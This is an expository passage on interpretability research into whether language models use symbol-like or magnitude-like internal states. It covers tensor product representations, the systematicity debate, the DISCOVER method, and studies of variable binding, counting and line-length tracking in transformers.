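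{John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}

which is also the set for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, would separate the two sentences, but a network would then need nearly as many features as there are sentences. The proposal also leaves systematicity unexplained. John-agent and John-patient are separate features that have only their labels in common, so a network could easily have one without the other.

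Adding vectors does not solve the problem either. McCoy uses the sentence "cats chase dogs" to show why. Suppose that cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1). Their sum is (1, 1) in either order, and adding a vector for "chase" changes both sums by the same amount. Vectors for the roles do not help if the network only adds them. With subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1), the two sentences give

cats + subject + dogs + object = (3, 1)

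dogs + subject + cats + object = (3, 1)

A sum of this kind records which words and which roles are present but not how they are paired.

### A tensor product by hand

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, solved the problem by multiplying each filler with its role before adding. The tensor product of two vectors, written ⊗, contains every product of an entry of one with an entry of the other. If the filler has n entries and the role has m, the result has n × m entries, which we can arrange as a matrix with one row for each entry of the filler. For cats ⊗ subject, the top row is 1 × (1, 1) and the bottom row is 0 × (1, 1). A tensor product representation of a sentence is the sum of such matrices. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences work out like this:

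| Matrix | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| dogs ⊗ object | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **Sum: "cats chase dogs"** | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| dogs ⊗ subject | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| cats ⊗ object | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Sum: "dogs chase cats"** | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The two sums are now different. It is also possible to recover the filler of each role, a step called unbinding. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", we multiply the matrix by subject/2, which is (½, ½):

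top row: 1 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 1

bottom row: 1 × ½ + (−1) × ½ = 0

The result is (1, 0), the vector for cats. The same step applied to "dogs chase cats" gives (0, 1), the vector for dogs. The step works because the dot product of the subject vector with itself is 2, and its dot product with the object vector is 0. Multiplying by subject/2 therefore keeps the subject's filler at its original size and removes the object's.

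The roles need not be at right angles. If the object vector were (1, 0) instead, we could unbind the subject with (0, 1), whose dot product is 1 with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector. Vectors like this exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. But a two-dimensional space has room for only two such roles. Suppose we go back to the original vectors and squeeze in the verb with the role (1, 0). Unbinding the subject then gives

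cats + ½ chase

The leftover half is interference, the same effect that occurs in superposition. A network could often still identify the filler by choosing the word whose vector is closest to the result. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation, because a representation that holds too much loses accuracy gradually.

Tensor products can also be nested, which deals with the sentence about John, Mary, Bill and Sally. We encode each clause as a sum of bindings and then bind the whole clause to a role of its own:

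(John ⊗ agent + loves ⊗ verb + Mary ⊗ patient) ⊗ first clause

\+ (Bill ⊗ agent + hates ⊗ verb + Sally ⊗ patient) ⊗ second clause

Swapping Mary and Sally now changes the total, but the representation is larger. With 1,000 entries for each filler, 10 for each role and 10 for each clause, it has 100,000 entries.

Real networks have vectors of fixed length, so McCoy uses a version that passes the sum through one more step:

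activation = W( f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … ) + b

Each f is a filler and each r is its role. The matrix W stretches, rotates or compresses the result into a vector of the right length, and b shifts it. Someone looking at the resulting numbers would see no sign of cats or subjects, although the structure could still be there.

Transformers have no component that computes tensor products, but they may not need one. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so the binding problem arises only when it gathers several words at one position. Suppose one attention head copies the subject to that position and another copies the object. Each head multiplies what it copies by its own matrices before adding it to the residual stream, so the same noun would add a different vector depending on its role. The sum of the two vectors fits McCoy's formula.

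### Whether the parts have to be present

In *Compositionality: A Connectionist Variation on a Classical Theme* (1990), the philosopher Tim van Gelder separated two ways for an expression to have parts. Written sentences are concatenative, because the words themselves appear in the sentence. A scheme is functionally compositional if there are general and reliable procedures for building an expression from its parts and for getting the parts back, whether or not they appear in it. Arithmetic offers a simple example. Let cats be 1 and dogs be 3, and encode a sentence as 2 to the power of the subject times 3 to the power of the object:

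"cats chase dogs" = 2¹ × 3³ = 54

"dogs chase cats" = 2³ × 3¹ = 24

Anyone can recover the nouns by factoring, but neither 1 nor 3 appears in "54". Tensor products are functionally compositional too.

David Chalmers replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn in two 1990 papers. *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* argued that their reasoning would rule out systematicity in every network, even though they accepted that networks could implement symbol systems, which can be systematic. For *Syntactic Transformations on Distributed Representations*, Chalmers used one network to compress sentences into vectors and trained another to turn the vector of an active sentence, such as "John loves Michael", into the vector of its passive. The second network did this in one pass, without extracting the words first, and it also worked on sentences outside its training set. A Classical machine has to take an expression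 apart to rearrange it, so Chalmers saw the network as more than an implementation of one.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered Smolensky in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990). They held that one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if the first is present whenever the second is. Whenever someone writes "John loves the girl", they also write "John". A tensor product doesn't meet this condition, because the vector for cats need not exist anywhere in the network while it holds the matrix for "cats chase dogs". Fodor and McLaughlin argued that an absent constituent cannot cause anything, so the constituents of a tensor product cannot explain what the network does. They also argued that a theory of the mind should explain why minds have to be systematic. Showing that a network can be systematic doesn't explain this, since someone could just as well wire up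 an unsystematic one.

The vector (1, 0) for cats is not among the rows or columns of the matrix for "cats chase dogs". But a later unit that averages the two entries in the top row computes 1 for "cats chase dogs" and 0 for "dogs chase cats", so it responds to whether cats are the subject. Fodor and McLaughlin could insist that the whole matrix caused the response and the constituent did not. They and Smolensky would still make the same predictions about the unit, so their disagreement here is about what counts as a cause.

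Their point about where the constituents come from is stronger. The same matrix is also the sum of (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) and (1, −1) ⊗ (0, 1), which uses different fillers and roles. The matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either decomposition. If later units unbind it with (½, ½), we have reason to say that it contains cats as the subject. On a tape, by contrast, anyone who knows the alphabet can find the constituents before the machine uses them. Researchers who find a tensor product that fits a network's activations therefore still have to show that the network uses those fillers and roles.

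The demand that systematicity be necessary is harder to use as an objection to networks in particular, because Classical machines can be unsystematic too. The grammar that never allows "John" as an object is an example. For both kinds of system, something about how the system develops has to rule out the unsystematic versions.

### Three views of symbols in networks

In the response to commentators published with the 1988 article, Smolensky set out several positions on how symbolic theories relate to networks. Three of them still organise the debate:

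- **Eliminativism** holds that symbolic descriptions have no real part in explaining what networks or minds do. They are folklore that a better theory will replace.
- **Implementationalism** holds that a successful network runs a symbol system exactly, as a chip runs a program. The symbolic description is complete and precise, and the network matters only as hardware.
- **Limitivism**, Smolensky's own view, holds that symbolic descriptions are approximately true of networks and become more accurate under certain conditions, while only the numerical description is exact.

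Smolensky compared limitivism to the relation between Newtonian and quantum mechanics. Quantum theory does not allow perfectly rigid bodies, so Newton's laws are strictly false. Those laws still explain why bridges stand, and quantum theory explains why the laws work as well as they do. Several commentators had overlooked this middle position. David Touretzky took Smolensky to be defining eliminativism, while another commentator called the same article a strong form of implementationalism.

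One commentator doubted that exactness was the right test. Real brains probably fit every formal model only approximately, including connectionist ones, so requiring a complete and precise description may rule out too much. The philosophers Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton added that a symbolic process could be real even if it depended entirely on something else. A person enters a contract by signing their name, and the contract is as real as the movement of the pen. In the same way, a brain might manipulate symbols by doing numerical computation.

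The positions do differ in what they predict about errors. An exact symbol system should treat every filler of a role alike, so if an operation works for "cats" but fails for a rarer noun, an implementationalist has to blame noise or limited resources, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn did with the sentence about the man, the boy and the girl. A limitivist expects such errors and expects them to follow from numerical details, such as how much two role vectors overlap. McCoy favours limitivism because tensor products approximate the activations of trained language models closely but not perfectly. Limitivism is also easier to defend than its rivals because it allows any degree of approximation. To test it, researchers must specify in advance how good the approximation should be and where it should break down.

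### Why systematic behaviour does not reveal the format

For a long time researchers approached the question through behaviour, by testing compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When the training data contained "jump" only as a command by itself, the networks almost always failed on "jump twice". McCoy recounts a similar 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

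Later results were better. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small artificial languages, each with its own rules, so it had to learn to infer new rules from a few examples. Millière and Buckner report that the transformer matched human accuracy on new instructions and made similar errors. Critics found that it failed on trivial variations and could not handle more repetitions than its training had included. Whether these failures count against it depends on whether we compare it with an ideal symbol system or with people, who aren't perfectly systematic either.

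As of 2026, the evidence for systematicity in transformers varies with the kind of generalisation tested. In controlled tests, ordinary transformers are nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar structures, but at first they failed almost completely on new structures, such as prepositional phrases nested more deeply than in training. Millière and Buckner note that part of this failure came from quirks in how the tests wrote down meanings, and that performance improved significantly when researchers removed those quirks. These tests mostly use small models and artificial data, so they are weak evidence about the limits of the largest models. Large models appear to handle complex new sentences, and they can also work with meaningless symbols. Smolensky and colleagues gave GPT-4 one example, in which "J was V by K" became "V K J", and it correctly turned "B was V by C" into "V C B".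 Such successes are hard to explain because large models' training data are so vast that nobody can easily tell which combinations are new to them.

Even perfect systematicity would not show that a model uses symbols. With 100 nouns, there are 10,000 sentences of the form "x chases y". A table with a separate entry for each sentence would give the same answers as a system that combines 100 noun vectors with two role vectors. A table for all of English would be too large to store, but a model could still mix stored combinations with partial rules in ways that behavioural tests cannot separate.

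Language models may also acquire systematicity from their training text, a source that Fodor and Pylyshyn did not have to consider. The people who wrote that text can say both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", and a network could become systematic by imitating them, even if nothing in its design favoured systematic behaviour. Systematic behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of constituent structure in a language model than in an animal that had learned without language.

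Unsystematic behaviour is not conclusive either. McCoy gives the example of word2vec, an early program that learned one vector for each word. Its vectors had the compositional pattern already seen with "king" and "queen", but the program was a lookup table. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, word2vec would not have learned the right vector for it. A network could likewise have compositional representations for the combinations in its training data and still fail on new ones.

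To separate these possibilities, researchers have to edit the representations. In the toy example, a researcher who has only compared "cats chase cats" with "cats chase dogs" knows only what changes when dogs replace cats as the object. The difference between the two matrices has the rows −1, 1 and 1, −1. Unbinding it with object/2 gives (−1, 1), which is dogs minus cats. Binding this to the subject role and adding it to the matrix for "cats chase dogs" gives the rows 0, 0 and 2, 0, which is the matrix for "dogs chase dogs". If the network combines fillers with roles, it should behave as though dogs were chasing dogs, even though the researcher never observed dogs as a subject. If it has a separate, unrelated feature for each word in each position, there is no reason for the edit to work.

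## Evidence that trained transformers use symbol-like states

When researchers change a single filler or role in a language model's activations, the model usually behaves as though its input had changed in the same way. McCoy, Paul Soulos, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky made 31 types of edit to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model. One type moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject. On average, the model gave the answer that matched the edited input 90 per cent of the time. The team calculated each edit from a tensor product representation fitted to the model's activations, so the evidence depends on how they fitted it and what else could explain the fit.

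### How DISCOVER works

The team's method, DISCOVER, tests whether a tensor product formula can stand in for a network's own activations. Their simplest example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, compresses the list into a single vector. The other half, the decoder, writes the reversed list from that vector alone, so the vector must hold both the letters and their order. The method has four steps:

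1. The researchers choose the fillers and roles. Here the fillers are letters and the roles are positions in the list.
2. They fit the formula W( f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … ) + b to the encoder's vectors. A training program adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the squared difference is as small as it can make it.
3. For lists that they kept out of the fitting, they give the decoder the formula's output instead of the encoder's vector.
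4. They count how often the decoder still writes the whole list correctly.

The last two steps are needed because a formula could closely approximate the encoder's vectors and still omit something the decoder uses.

The team compared five ways of assigning roles. For the list Q M Z C, they are:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
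| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after |
| Neighbours | start and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and end |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present |

The bag-of-words scheme is a control. It gives every letter the same role, so the formula records which letters are in the list but not their order.

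With bidirectional roles, the decoder was right at least 99.98 per cent of the time in all ten copies of the network. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, while left-to-right roles and the bag of words did poorly. Left-to-right roles would have been a reasonable way to store a list, so their failure suggests that the formula can't be made to fit just anything. With left-to-right roles, for example, every fitted formula has to satisfy

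TPR(Q M Z) − TPR(Q S) + TPR(V S) = TPR(V M Z)

where TPR stands for the formula's output. The terms for Q in first place cancel, as do those for S in second place. A network that assigned an unrelated vector to each list would have no reason to obey this equation.

The team then trained four kinds of network, including transformers, to copy, reverse or interleave lists. Bidirectional roles gave an average accuracy of at least 0.97 in every case. The bag of words also worked reasonably well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. The networks seem to have relied on order mainly when their task required it.

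### From lists to language models

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, but McCoy expected information about the sentence to collect at the full stop, the first position that can attend to every word. The team studied GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-14b, Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b. For each model, they trained new decoders to reconstruct a sentence or list from the activation at its full stop. The decoders always correctly reconstructed sentences like "The spy helped the poet". They usually reproduced more than 85 per cent of word lists and more than half of a set of complex sentences exactly.

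In all seven models, the formula could replace these activations with little or no loss. For the complex sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar. This was true even for decoders trained to output a grammatical analysis of the sentence, so the full stop seems to store mainly word order.

The decoders were separate networks, however, and a language model might never use the information they recovered. The team therefore gave GPT-OSS-20b six tasks and used the model as the decoder. Three of the tasks were to work out sums such as 7 + −6 × 3, choose the conclusion that follows from two premises, and predict the output of short Python programs. The other three were to turn active sentences into passive ones, past tense into present, and statements into yes/no questions. For each problem, the team replaced the model's activations at every layer and every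 token, except those in the instructions and worked examples, which were the same in every prompt. GPT-OSS then generated its answer from the replacements.

In the best formula, each position stores every token so far, and each stored token has a two-part role. In "The spy helped the poet", the activation at "poet" includes a term for "spy" with the role "subject noun, as stored at the object noun". GPT-OSS did almost as well with activations built from these roles as with its own. The largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. With its own activations, the model's accuracy was 76 per cent on the logic problems and about 94 per cent or more on the other tasks.

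This result is stronger evidence about how the model stores a problem than about how it represents intermediate results. Each term in the formula depends on one filler and its role, so the sum has no term for the product of −6 and 3. GPT-OSS can evidently reach −11 without one, since it can still calculate while it generates the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the model normally computes the product earlier.

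### Editing one part at a time

A tensor product representation is a sum, so researchers can replace one part by subtracting a term and adding another. To change the third letter of Q M Z to U, the team computed

new activation = old activation − W( Z ⊗ third ) + W( U ⊗ third )

This edit changes every number in the vector by a small, specific amount. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, they found the new features by running the model on another prompt. McCoy's team calculated their edits from the fitted formula, so the edits also test whether the formula is right about the individual parts.

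In GPT-OSS, the team had to edit every later token that should contain the changed item, at every layer. They tried each type of edit on 100 problems. Some of the results were:

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change a number in a sum | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 0.978 |
| Change a letter in a Python list | 0.99 |
| Change which function the program calls | 0.95 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 0.950 |
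| Move an adjective from object to subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 0.958 |

For example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Moving a relative clause can require a verb in it to change from singular to plural, and the model made that change too. The mean over all 31 types was 0.903, lower than nearly every figure in the table, so some of the other edits must have worked less well.

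The team also tried editing only the token they wanted to change. This worked almost as well for replacing a filler but much worse for changing a role. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself and to spread information about its place in the structure over later tokens.

Moving an adjective might only change its place in the word order, with no effect on any grammatical role. To check, McCoy compared pairs of sentences such as these:

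- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, attaching "popular" to "librarian" moves the word from fifth to eighth place, but the grammatical change differs. If only word order mattered, the edit for either sentence should also work on the other. For sentences of this type in the tense task, the right edit always worked and the wrong one never did, but with relative clauses the wrong edit worked up to 61 per cent of the time. Grammatical roles therefore matter to the model, though word order may still influence some of them.

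### Combinations that the formula has not seen

The formula could also fit just because the filler and role vectors are long enough for the fitting process to learn, in effect, a separate vector for each pair, such as "cats as subject". The formula would then describe a list of unrelated features, the kind of system that Fodor and Pylyshyn said could not explain systematicity.

To rule this out, McCoy withheld some letter-position pairs from the fitting. For example, the team might fit the formula to many lists containing the letter C, but none with C in third place, and then test it on lists with C there. Suppose a test list contains three withheld pairs. Even if the formula places every other letter correctly, three letters and three positions remain. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to match them, so guessing succeeds one time in six. With n withheld pairs, the chance is 1/n!.

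The team tested this reasoning on two encoders it had built. One computed tensor products, and the other gave each pair its own random vector. DISCOVER fitted both encoders well on familiar pairs, but only the tensor-product encoder on withheld pairs. A good fit on familiar pairs is therefore weak evidence of systematic structure.

In the middle layers of all seven language models, DISCOVER did far better than chance on withheld pairs. It also beat chance on five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, all but arithmetic. When the team tuned the method on problems with two withheld pairs, accuracy was 0.43 in arithmetic, below the chance level of 0.5, and at least 0.94 in the other tasks. McCoy doesn't explain the arithmetic result. There may have been too few different digits to fit the formula well, or GPT-OSS may combine numbers with positions less systematically than it does words.

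These tests also relied on a penalty for using more dimensions than the formula needs. In the three language models where the team compared fits with and without the penalty, accuracy on withheld pairs at the full stop was between 0.86 and 0.90 with it and zero without it. The penalty steers the fitting towards systematic solutions, but it couldn't have produced correct vectors for withheld pairs if the models' vectors had followed no pattern.

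### Exact or approximate symbols

McCoy takes these results as support for limitivism, the view that symbolic descriptions of networks are approximately true. One reason is that the edits to GPT-OSS usually worked but failed about a tenth of the time. A system that treated the targeted items as exact symbols should have responded correctly every time.

The other reason is that the complex-sentence decoder for the middle layer of GPT-OSS reconstructed 96 per cent of sentences from the formula's approximations but only 71 per cent from the model's real activations, even though the team had trained it only on the real ones. In McCoy's interpretation, the decoder learned to rely on a role structure that the real activations follow imprecisely. The formula follows it exactly, so the decoder makes fewer mistakes.

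If the decoder does better when the symbolic structure is cleaner, it is hard to see how symbols could be mere folklore, as eliminativists hold. But the evidence doesn't clearly favour limitivism over implementationalism, which holds that a successful network runs a symbol system exactly. An edit can fail because the fitted formula is slightly wrong, even if the model's symbols are exact. The activation at a full stop probably also contains information about what comes next, and a formula fitted to many sentences would lose some of it. An implementationalist could treat both effects as noise around an exact code.

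McCoy accepts that the deviations might be noise but suggests they could also help models combine strict rules with statistical judgements. The team leaves the nature of the deviations to future work, so it is not yet known whether they depend on numerical details such as overlap between role vectors, as a limitivist would expect.

### What the researchers bring to the result

People must propose the roles for DISCOVER, so one worry is that a scheme with enough roles would fit anything. McCoy replies that adding roles often doesn't help. In the letter tasks, the neighbour-based scheme, with 729 roles, did worse than the bidirectional scheme, with 21. In the Python task, a scheme with 99 roles slightly outperformed one with 1,329. The team chose roles by hand because they wanted to know how networks encode a structure that a task clearly requires. A 2020 version of the method could learn the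 roles itself.

Even so, a good fit doesn't show which roles a model uses. Bidirectional roles include the left-to-right position, so they would also fit a network that stored only that position. McCoy also points out that the other leading schemes for encoding structure in vectors are special cases of the formula, because W can stretch and mix its output freely. The results are evidence that models combine fillers and roles in some systematic way, but an auditor could not treat the fitted roles as a complete and exact list of what a model represents.

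The results also do not establish whether the fillers themselves are symbols. DISCOVER gives each filler its own vector and does not restrict how the vectors relate. The vectors for 7, 8 and 9 could lie in order along a line, in which case GPT-OSS would be combining magnitudes according to structure. McCoy used only discrete fillers but notes that tensor products can also take continuous ones. The experiments are therefore evidence for combinatorial structure, but much weaker evidence that the links between states and contents are arbitrary.

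The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. McCoy acknowledges that a short program could do all six perfectly. Much of ordinary language, however, involves judgements of degree. Results from the networks that learned to sort letters suggest that models represent structure when a task requires it, so success on grammar exercises and Python lists is weak evidence of how GPT-OSS represents whether the tone of a letter is friendly.

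The tests with withheld pairs also don't show that the language models can handle new combinations, because the team withheld the pairs from the formula but not from the models. The models could still have the weakness that McCoy illustrates with word2vec. To find out, researchers would have to train a language model without certain combinations and then examine how it represents them.

### Attention heads that work with variables

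DISCOVER describes the states a model produces, but not the steps that produce them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps in Meta's Llama3-70B. They gave the model two examples of a pattern made from random words, followed by an unfinished third. In the pattern ABA, the last word repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. The model completed 95 per cent of the patterns correctly.

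Suppose the prompt is "cup oak cup, rug jar rug, sun map", so that the next word should be "sun". Yang and colleagues propose that the model finds it in three stages:

1. In early layers, **symbol abstraction heads** compare the words within each example. At the second "cup", they attend to the first "cup" and copy its position instead of the word. The result marks the item as an A, whatever the word is.
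2. In middle layers, **symbolic induction heads** at the end of the prompt attend to the last item of each example and predict that the next item is also an A.
3. In late layers, **retrieval heads** attend to the A of the unfinished example and copy the word there, "sun".

To test this, the researchers paired each prompt with one that had the same answer but the other pattern. For the example above, that would be "oak cup cup, jar rug rug, map sun", which also continues with "sun". They copied the outputs of particular heads from the second prompt into the first. If those outputs stood for the word "sun", the answer should stay the same. If they stood for the variable B, the model should apply ABB to "sun map" and answer "map", which is wrong for both original prompts. The researchers measured the effect as

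s = ( new score of "map" − new score of "sun" ) − ( old score of "map" − old score of "sun" )

A positive s means the copied outputs pushed the model towards "map". Heads with high values of s appeared in early layers at the last item of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, as the proposal predicts. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the pattern the same and swapped only the words of the unfinished example.

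When Yang and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all the low-scoring heads in the same layers to get the same effect. The high-scoring heads are therefore necessary for the task, and changing their outputs changes the model's answer in the predicted way.

This resembles the role and filler structure that McCoy found, with A as the role and "sun" as the filler. But the early heads also assign the same variable to items that share nothing except their place in a pattern, which is closer to an arbitrary symbol than anything DISCOVER tests for. The heads' outputs still carried some information about the particular words, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the model only approximates their three-stage procedure. They suggest that this leftover information could explain why language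 models reason better about some subjects than others when the logic is the same. The evidence comes from one model and two very simple patterns, and the researchers used only 20 prompts to measure the effects of copying.

### How models bind entities to attributes

A reader of "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie" has to remember who loves what. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt began the study of how language models do this with *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), which proposed that models mark each entity and its attribute with matching "binding IDs". Their experiments used only two or three pairs at a time. Later researchers concluded that models find the answer by position, for example by looking up the second pair.

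Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that position is only part of the explanation. They ran a model on two prompts like these:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They then copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer depends on what that activation contains:

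| Answer after copying | What the activation contains |
|---|---|
| jam | a position: the second pair |
| ale | the entity in the question: Ann |
| pie | a pointer to the answer: "pie" |
| tea | nothing that affects the answer |

The first three mechanisms are called positional, lexical and reflexive. "Pie" could also appear because the model's answer was already fixed before the copying, so a further experiment was run to confirm that the pointer exists. A model needs such a pointer because a token can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "Tim" can't receive information about "tea", so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name that has "tea" stored with it.

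With 20 groups of entities, position determined the small model Gemma-2-2b's answers near the beginning and end of the list, but only about 20 per cent of them in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right position, and the model chose closer groups more often. The lexical and reflexive signals each favoured a single item. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of signals in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formula combining all three signals had 95 per cent agreement with the models' next-word probabilities.

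We would expect near misses if the model stored position as a magnitude with limited resolution. An exact symbol for "tenth" should be no easier to confuse with "eleventh" than with "third". The lexical and reflexive signals behave more like symbols, since they pick out one item without favouring its neighbours. Binding, the problem tensor products were meant to solve, therefore seems to involve both kinds of state in these models.

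*Slot Machines* examines how a model can represent several entities at a single token. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports two "slots", one for the current entity and one for the entity before it. The vector for "the current entity has trait X" is largely unlike the vector for "the previous entity has trait X". A tensor product could produce this pattern, because

(X ⊗ current) · (X ⊗ previous) = (X · X) × (current · previous)

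which is zero if the two role vectors are at right angles. But separate features for each combination could also be at right angles, so the finding doesn't show that the slots share a representation of X. The models that the researchers tested also made only restricted use of the slot for the previous entity. In a classical symbol system, an operation that works on a filler in one role should be easy to apply in another. The researchers note that newer frontier models can do a task that this restriction should make difficult, which suggests that those models have a better way of binding entities or a way around the limit.

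### Counts that networks store and counts that they recompute

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) asked whether small networks that learn to count use a variable, as a program would. Each network saw 1 to 20 tokens of one kind, then a signal, and had to produce the same number of response tokens. A simple program could do this with one variable, adding one for each token before the signal, subtracting one for each response, and stopping at zero.

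The researchers looked for that variable by learning a rotation of the network's activations that put the count into its own set of dimensions. They then replaced the count in one run with the count from another and checked whether the network stopped where the program would. In recurrent networks, this usually worked. Searching for directions across the whole vector was important because in one network, two individual units followed the count closely, but swapping their values gave the predicted behaviour only 40 per cent of the time.

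Grant and colleagues call these variables "symbol-like" because they act like variables in a program. They found that swaps failed more often for larger counts and for counts that were further apart. By Maley's definition, a state that moves along a line as the count rises is analog, even if it moves in steps. The same state can therefore act as a variable in a program and represent its value by magnitude. These errors are weaker evidence for this because both the networks and the method used to find the variable were trained more on small numbers.

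In one version of the task, the recurrent networks didn't match the program well under a rotation. When the researchers allowed any invertible linear transformation, the match rose above 95 per cent, but so did the match to a different program that kept two counts instead of one. The single count is the difference between those two, so a flexible enough transformation can convert between them. DISCOVER also fits a linear transformation, which is another reason to treat its roles as one workable description among several.

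The transformers solved the task differently, by recomputing the answer from the whole sequence at each new token. They did this in part by counting each earlier token as plus one and each response as minus one. Grant and colleagues replaced the entire activation at the latest token, after the first of two layers, with one from a run that had reached a different count. The transformers' behaviour did not change about 96 per cent of the time, so they could not have been relying on a running count stored there.

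Grant and colleagues prove that shallow transformers have to do something like this. If each count depends on the one stored at the previous token, a transformer needs another attention layer for every step, because information from one position can reach the next only by moving up a layer. Two layers are not enough to count to 20 this way. Large language models have many more layers and could carry a running count further, but an auditor who finds no stored count in one can't conclude that it isn't counting. A model that writes a chain of thought can get around the limit by writing down each total and reading it back as input.

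## Evidence that trained transformers use magnitude-like states

Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line of text by moving a point along a curve in its activations, and compares that point with others to determine when to start a new line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced most of this mechanism and tested it by editing the model's activations. Their study is the clearest evidence so far that a large language model computes with magnitudes. There is more research on how models represent written numbers, but its results are harder to interpret because researchers disagree about how the numbers are encoded, and some of the patterns they find may not affect the model's behavior.

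### A task that requires counting

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width. To continue such a text correctly, a model has to predict a newline token whenever the next word wouldn't fit on the line. The model receives only a sequence of tokens, which aren't labelled with their lengths in characters, and the text doesn't state the width.

In one prompt used by Gurnee and colleagues, lines have at most 50 characters, and the unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. They paired this with a prompt about the element with atomic number 50, where the next word, "tin", fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

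To get both prompts right, the model needs the number of characters so far, the line width, the difference between the two, and the length of a word it hasn't written yet. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

### The count as a curve

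A linear probe could read the character count from the residual stream after layer 1 almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit. To test whether the model stores the count as a distance in one direction, the researchers averaged the activations at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and looked for the directions in which the 150 averages differed most. It took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of the variance, and within them the averages lie in order along a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Such a curve is a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which a represented quantity changes smoothly.

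The researchers first noticed the count in ten features, which they found with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. One feature is active when the line has about 35 to 55 characters, another at about 45 to 65, and features for longer lines cover wider ranges. Each feature alone looks like a symbol for "roughly this far along". But for most counts, two features are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Together, the ten features closely reproduce the whole curve. A list of the features and a drawing of the curve therefore describe the same state, but the list is longer and hides the order. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra difficulty a "complexity tax".

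The curve is an analog representation by Maley's definition, because points further along it stand for larger counts. It is not very precise, since probes trained to identify the exact count were typically off by about 5 characters.

One reason to use a curve is that 150 points on a straight line would either be very close together or span a huge range of vector lengths. Transformers rescale their activations before each block, which removes much of the difference in length. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the points stay about equally far from the origin. A side effect of the bending is what the researchers call ringing. As two counts get further apart, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then partly recovers, so only position along the curve preserves the order of the counts.

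Attention heads in the first two layers build the curve. A typical head attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output roughly estimates the character count as the number of tokens times an average length of about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Each head in the first of these layers contributes an almost straight piece, and the pieces add up to a curve. Five such heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

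### Comparing two counts by rotation

The model also counts the characters between earlier newlines and stores this line width at the newline tokens, on a second curve. "Boundary heads" then compare the character count, carried by the query at the current token, with the line width, carried by the key at the newline. Their weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

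A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose both curves were circles on which each character took up 2°, and the head rotated the count forward by 10°. The attention score for count i and width k would be

score = cos( 2°·k − 2°·i − 10° )

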